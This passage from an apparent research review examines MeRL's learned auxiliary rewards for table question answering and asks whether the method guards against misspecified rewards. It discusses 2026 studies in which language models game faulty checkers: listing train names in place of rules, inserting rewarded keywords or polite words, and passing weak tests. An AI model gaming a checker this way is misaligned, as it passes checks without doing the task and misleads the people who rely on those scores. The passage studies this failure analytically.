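The annotated runs give more support to MeRL's premise. Cheng and colleagues used the annotations to discard doubtful programs from the search and to add 0.2 to a program's reward for each annotation it matched, in effect an auxiliary reward built from human labels. With all three objectives, the models then produced fewer spurious programs and more right answers on new tables. MAPO gained 3.6 points, several times what MeRL's learned reward added on either benchmark, but the tables, program language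 and encoder were different, and the annotations required human labour that MeRL avoids. Neither paper measures how many spurious programs MeRL removes, because Cheng and colleagues did not test MeRL and Agarwal and colleagues did not count spurious programs.

### Larger gains from better language models

A year after the MeRL paper, a different change to MAPO improved accuracy much more than MeRL had. *TABERT* (Yin, Neubig and colleagues, 2020) kept MAPO's training method but replaced the component that reads the question and the table, most of which MAPO had trained from scratch. Replacing it with BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, raised average accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 43.1% to 49.4%. The paper's own model, TaBERT, had additional training on about 26 million tables with their surrounding text, and its largest version reached 51.8%.

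That is a gain of 8.7 points, compared with 1.2 for MeRL's exploration and reward learning combined. Yin and colleagues attribute it partly to better matching between the words in a question and the columns of a table. MeRL's column features capture some of this correspondence crudely, so a pretrained model might make them partly redundant. The two methods could also complement each other, since a model that interprets questions better still receives the same reward for a spurious program as for a correct one. Yin and colleagues did not test the combination.

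By 2026, general-purpose language models had far exceeded all these scores. *TabTracer* (2026) reports 85.0% accuracy on the full test set of 4,344 questions, using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to search through sequences of table operations. The 0.8-point gain from MeRL's learned reward equals about 35 of those questions. Even without the search or any worked examples, Qwen3-32B answered about 76% correctly when allowed to reason before answering. Its developers may have trained it on some of these questions, which have been public since 2015, but that is unlikely to explain a lead of about 30 points over MeRL's ensemble.

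Other recent results are similar. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (Pyo, Seok and Lee, 2026) reports 84.3%, and *MoCA-Agent* (Abdallah, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.4%. *TableRoute* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) reached 79.7% with an older model and the benchmark's official scorer. *From Table to Cell* (2026) reports a much higher 94.1%, but its error margin is typical of a sample of only about 200 questions.

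Differences of a few points between these systems mean little, because not all the systems were scored by the same rule. Pyo and colleagues, for example, accept small differences in wording. They say the benchmark's stored answers are inconsistent in form, so exact matching would reject some correct answers.

Wang and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers on short tables and attributed 44% to a mismatch in meaning, such as choosing the wrong column or misreading a condition. Because they looked only at wrong answers, their count would exclude cases where a system chose the wrong column but still got the right answer.

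## How far does the method help with misspecified rewards?

In the 2019 paper's only sentence on AI safety, Agarwal and colleagues warn of reward hacking and say it may cause harm in real-world use, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei. Agarwal and Norouzi, the only two who signed the blog post, repeat the warning there and call the research a "small step" towards modelling rewards without human supervision. Neither the paper nor the post includes a safety experiment. The paper was written jointly, so it is no evidence that Schuurmans had a separate view on reward design.

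Any case for MeRL as a defence against reward hacking therefore depends on how the method works. MeRL evaluates its auxiliary reward by the policy's success on held-out contexts, but that success is measured by the original reward. A flaw that affects both training and validation may therefore not show up in the validation score.

### What a held-out score can detect

In the earlier worked example, following the instruction (F) succeeded in validation and the shortcut (S) failed. Suppose instead that F succeeds on a fraction v_F of the validation contexts and S on a fraction v_S. The validation score is then v_F × p + v_S × (1 − p), where p is the probability of F. At p = 0.5, the gradient for F's weight is 0.0625 × (v_F − v_S), and the gradient for S's weight is the negative of that.

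| F succeeds on | S succeeds on | Gradient for F's weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +0.0625 | MeRL favours F |
| 100% | 90% | +0.00625 | MeRL favours F, ten times more slowly |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | No preference |
| 0% | 100% | −0.0625 | MeRL favours S |

Medal tables, where coincidences are common, may resemble the 90% case. A larger validation set would measure the small difference more precisely but would not increase it. Validation contexts that differ from the training ones, like the altered physics in GERS, help only if the shortcut no longer earns the original reward there.

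The bottom row can arise when the reward is misspecified. The earlier rule rewards a program for naming whichever nation has rank 1. Under that rule, the silver program and the rank program both earn 1 on the original medal table, but only the rank program earns 1 on the made-up table. If the validation set included the made-up table, MeRL would adjust its weights to favour the rank program.

MeRL may not learn to rank a shortcut below the intended behaviour, even when the shortcut fails in validation, if the features don't distinguish the two. When both have the same feature values, any change to the weights changes their auxiliary rewards equally. MeRL also can't help a correct response that the original reward rejects, because it ranks only the responses that the original reward accepts.

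Agarwal and colleagues make a good argument for indirect optimization when a coincidence is confined to one validation table. Their argument does not cover a shortcut that works in both training and validation, because learning that shortcut raises the validation score.

Their evidence for the argument is thin. They did not test it directly by varying the number of spurious successes in the validation buffer. The nearest comparison is with the re-ranker, which they fitted directly to validation rewards, but its task was also harder. The signs of overfitting in the maze suggest that using validation rewards indirectly offers only partial protection.

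### When accidental successes do little harm

MeRL also works only if accidental successes make the policy measurably worse in new contexts. They did in the maze, but a 2026 experiment on programming found almost no such effect. Programming tests can be underspecified in the same way as an answer to a table question, since a wrong program may pass the few tests provided. A wrong response that passes an automatic check is called a false positive.

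In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short exercises. Half the copies earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other half for passing a different set of about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang kept everything else the same and ran each version five times.

The weak tests inflated training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang scored every copy on 292 held-out exercises using the larger test sets. The copies trained on strong tests led by only 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74), which is less than one exercise. A validation score would have given MeRL almost nothing to learn from, even with the stronger tests.

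One reason for the small effect is that many of the apparent false positives were not wrong programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 of them and judged 47.6% to be genuinely wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The others had causes such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and time limits. Untrained models also made the same kinds of error, and the false-positive share of rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps of training. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors and did not introduce new ones. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either, although the test for one of them could easily have missed a modest rise.

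The maze agents had to learn the whole task from their buffers, whereas these models could already program. Training with either set of tests raised their held-out scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so it had limited influence, good or bad. Larger models or longer training could give a different result. Weak tests may also have done some harm on 47 held-out exercises whose original tests were weak. The copies trained on strong tests led by 1.6 points there, but a second model family showed the opposite pattern.

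Zhang's data show another difficulty for any method that ranks successes, which is that there may be no correct program to rank. Training sampled eight programs at a time for each exercise. For some exercises, every program from the untrained model that passed the weak tests failed the strong ones. During training on those exercises, only 14.9% of the groups of eight with a mix of passes and failures contained a program that passed both sets of tests. An auxiliary reward cannot promote a correct program that is missing from the group, though a memory buffer might collect a few over time.

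### When one shortcut works everywhere

A flawed check can do much more damage when a single behavior satisfies it in every context. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles that describe trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A checker that tests only the labels will also accept a list of the eastbound trains by name, even though the list doesn't explain the labels.

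Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The checker for one copy used only the labels, while the checker for the other tested the rule on a version of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed, where a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails. In the label-only run, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the label-only score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one run of each kind on one type of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the checker, so it is good evidence that the checker caused the shortcut.

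Held-out puzzles would not have exposed this behaviour, because a model can list the trains in a new puzzle just as easily. Listing may earn more reward than trying to find a rule. Helff and colleagues tested existing models and found that GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, gave a valid rule for 3% of the hardest puzzles. On another 74%, its answers passed the label-only check but failed after renaming. Those figures are close to the bottom row of the table above, where MeRL favours the shortcut. A feature that counted train names would separate lists from rules well, but MeRL would learn to reward the names.

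Longer training may also introduce a new shortcut. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model used no shortcuts on 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning in the same setup, used 13.

### Why the two experiments disagree

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic checks and concluded that a policy's ability to find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. This would explain the difference between the two experiments. Zhang's weak tests accepted different wrong programs for different exercises, and all 55 programs in the largest cluster of genuinely wrong ones were distinct, so the policy had no obvious general trick to learn. In the other experiment, listing the trains works on every puzzle.

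The explanation would be circular if we could tell that a policy can learn an error only because some policy had learned it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding known errors to a reliable checker for decimal arithmetic. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but when the checker accepted a recognisable kind of wrong answer, progress could stop or reverse.

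In one test, the checker accepted any response containing a certain programming term. The model began to write code with invented output, and Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any response containing a polite opening word, the model added the word to mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

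Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to how often the untrained model already shows the rewarded habit and whether responses with that habit are more or less accurate than average, both of which they could measure before training. Common habits led to collapse when they went with less accurate answers and to a plateau when they went with more accurate ones. Rare habits that went with less accurate answers tended to fade.

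A checker's error rate alone was a poor guide to how much it harmed training. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer stopped progress early. One that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at the start but did more harm, probably because it pushed the model towards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

MeRL would not have caught the keyword habits, because relying on the same word earns reward on every held-out sum. It is better suited to habits that can spread from one context to another but fail often enough in validation to be noticed, such as reading "silver" as "gold" or confusing "Right" with "Up".

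The evidence behind the survey's conclusion is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Only seven studies tested a defence against learnable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

### Improving the check instead

The alternative is to use a check that fewer wrong responses can pass, instead of ranking the responses that pass the original one. Such a check usually requires information that MeRL does not use.

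Using the altered tables of Pasupat and Liang for all 14,152 training questions would require about 71,000 new human answers at five tables per question, even with only one worker per table. Human error also limits the benefit. The altered tables removed 98.3% of spurious programs when the answers were computed from hand-written correct programs, but 92.1% when they came from crowd workers. Allowing each program one disagreement with the workers cut the share of questions left with no program from 11.3% to 3%, but it also reduced the share of spurious programs removed to 78%.

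Altering the tables would also not have exposed the MAPO program that found the first "oldest living president" by taking the first row, because Pasupat and Liang kept sorted columns in order.

Renaming needs no new human answers, since only the names in the correct answer change, but the designer has to know in advance which changes should make no difference. Renaming also detects only responses that depend on particular names. If someone renamed every nation in the medal table, the gold program would still return the nation with the most silver medals.

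Extra tests need a reliable expected output for each input, and Zhang found that even the larger test sets rejected some correct programs. Improving only the worst tests would take less work. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count predicted which exercises would produce the most false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 exercises would remove about half of the false positives. But making this prediction requires a stronger set of tests for comparison.

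Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, used additional tables without needing new answers. They took the programs that returned the right answer to a question, replaced the column and cell names with names from each of 40 other tables, and ran the programs on those tables. They then discarded programs whose results differed too much from the rest.

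Such a vote can work even when most of the programs are spurious, because they are spurious in different ways. Pasupat and Liang grouped the roughly 25,000 successful programs for an average question by their outputs on 30 altered tables. This produced about 1,237 groups of around 20 programs each on average, while the correct group contained about 3,000 on average.

The vote needs a large pool of programs, and it fails if a wrong interpretation is the most popular. In an example from Lee and colleagues, "There are 2 black blocks", "at least two" won the vote over "exactly two". In a hand-checked sample of 30 examples from the same collection of statements about blocks, nearly all the programs that the vote would discard were spurious, but at the threshold used in the main experiments it discarded only 40% of the spurious programs. On WikiTableQuestions, filtering raised test accuracy from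 the 44.5% published for the original parser to 44.8%. MeRL's 44.1% came from a different parser, so these figures do not show which method deals better with spurious programs.

A better checker can help even if it is used for only part of training. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checkers with a correct one. Where the faulty checker's errors had caused a plateau, using the correct checker on every tenth step was enough to overcome most of the harm, but errors that had caused a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

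MeRL could also use a better check only on the validation set. The auxiliary reward would then learn from a score that counts the shortcut as a failure, while the policy still trained on the original rewards. In the train puzzles, testing validation answers on renamed objects would make the feature that counts train names useful for detecting the shortcut. For WikiTableQuestions, five altered tables for each of the 2,831 validation questions would need about 14,000 new answers, a fifth of what all 14,152 questions would need. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would still depend on features that can distinguish the shortcut from the intended behaviour.
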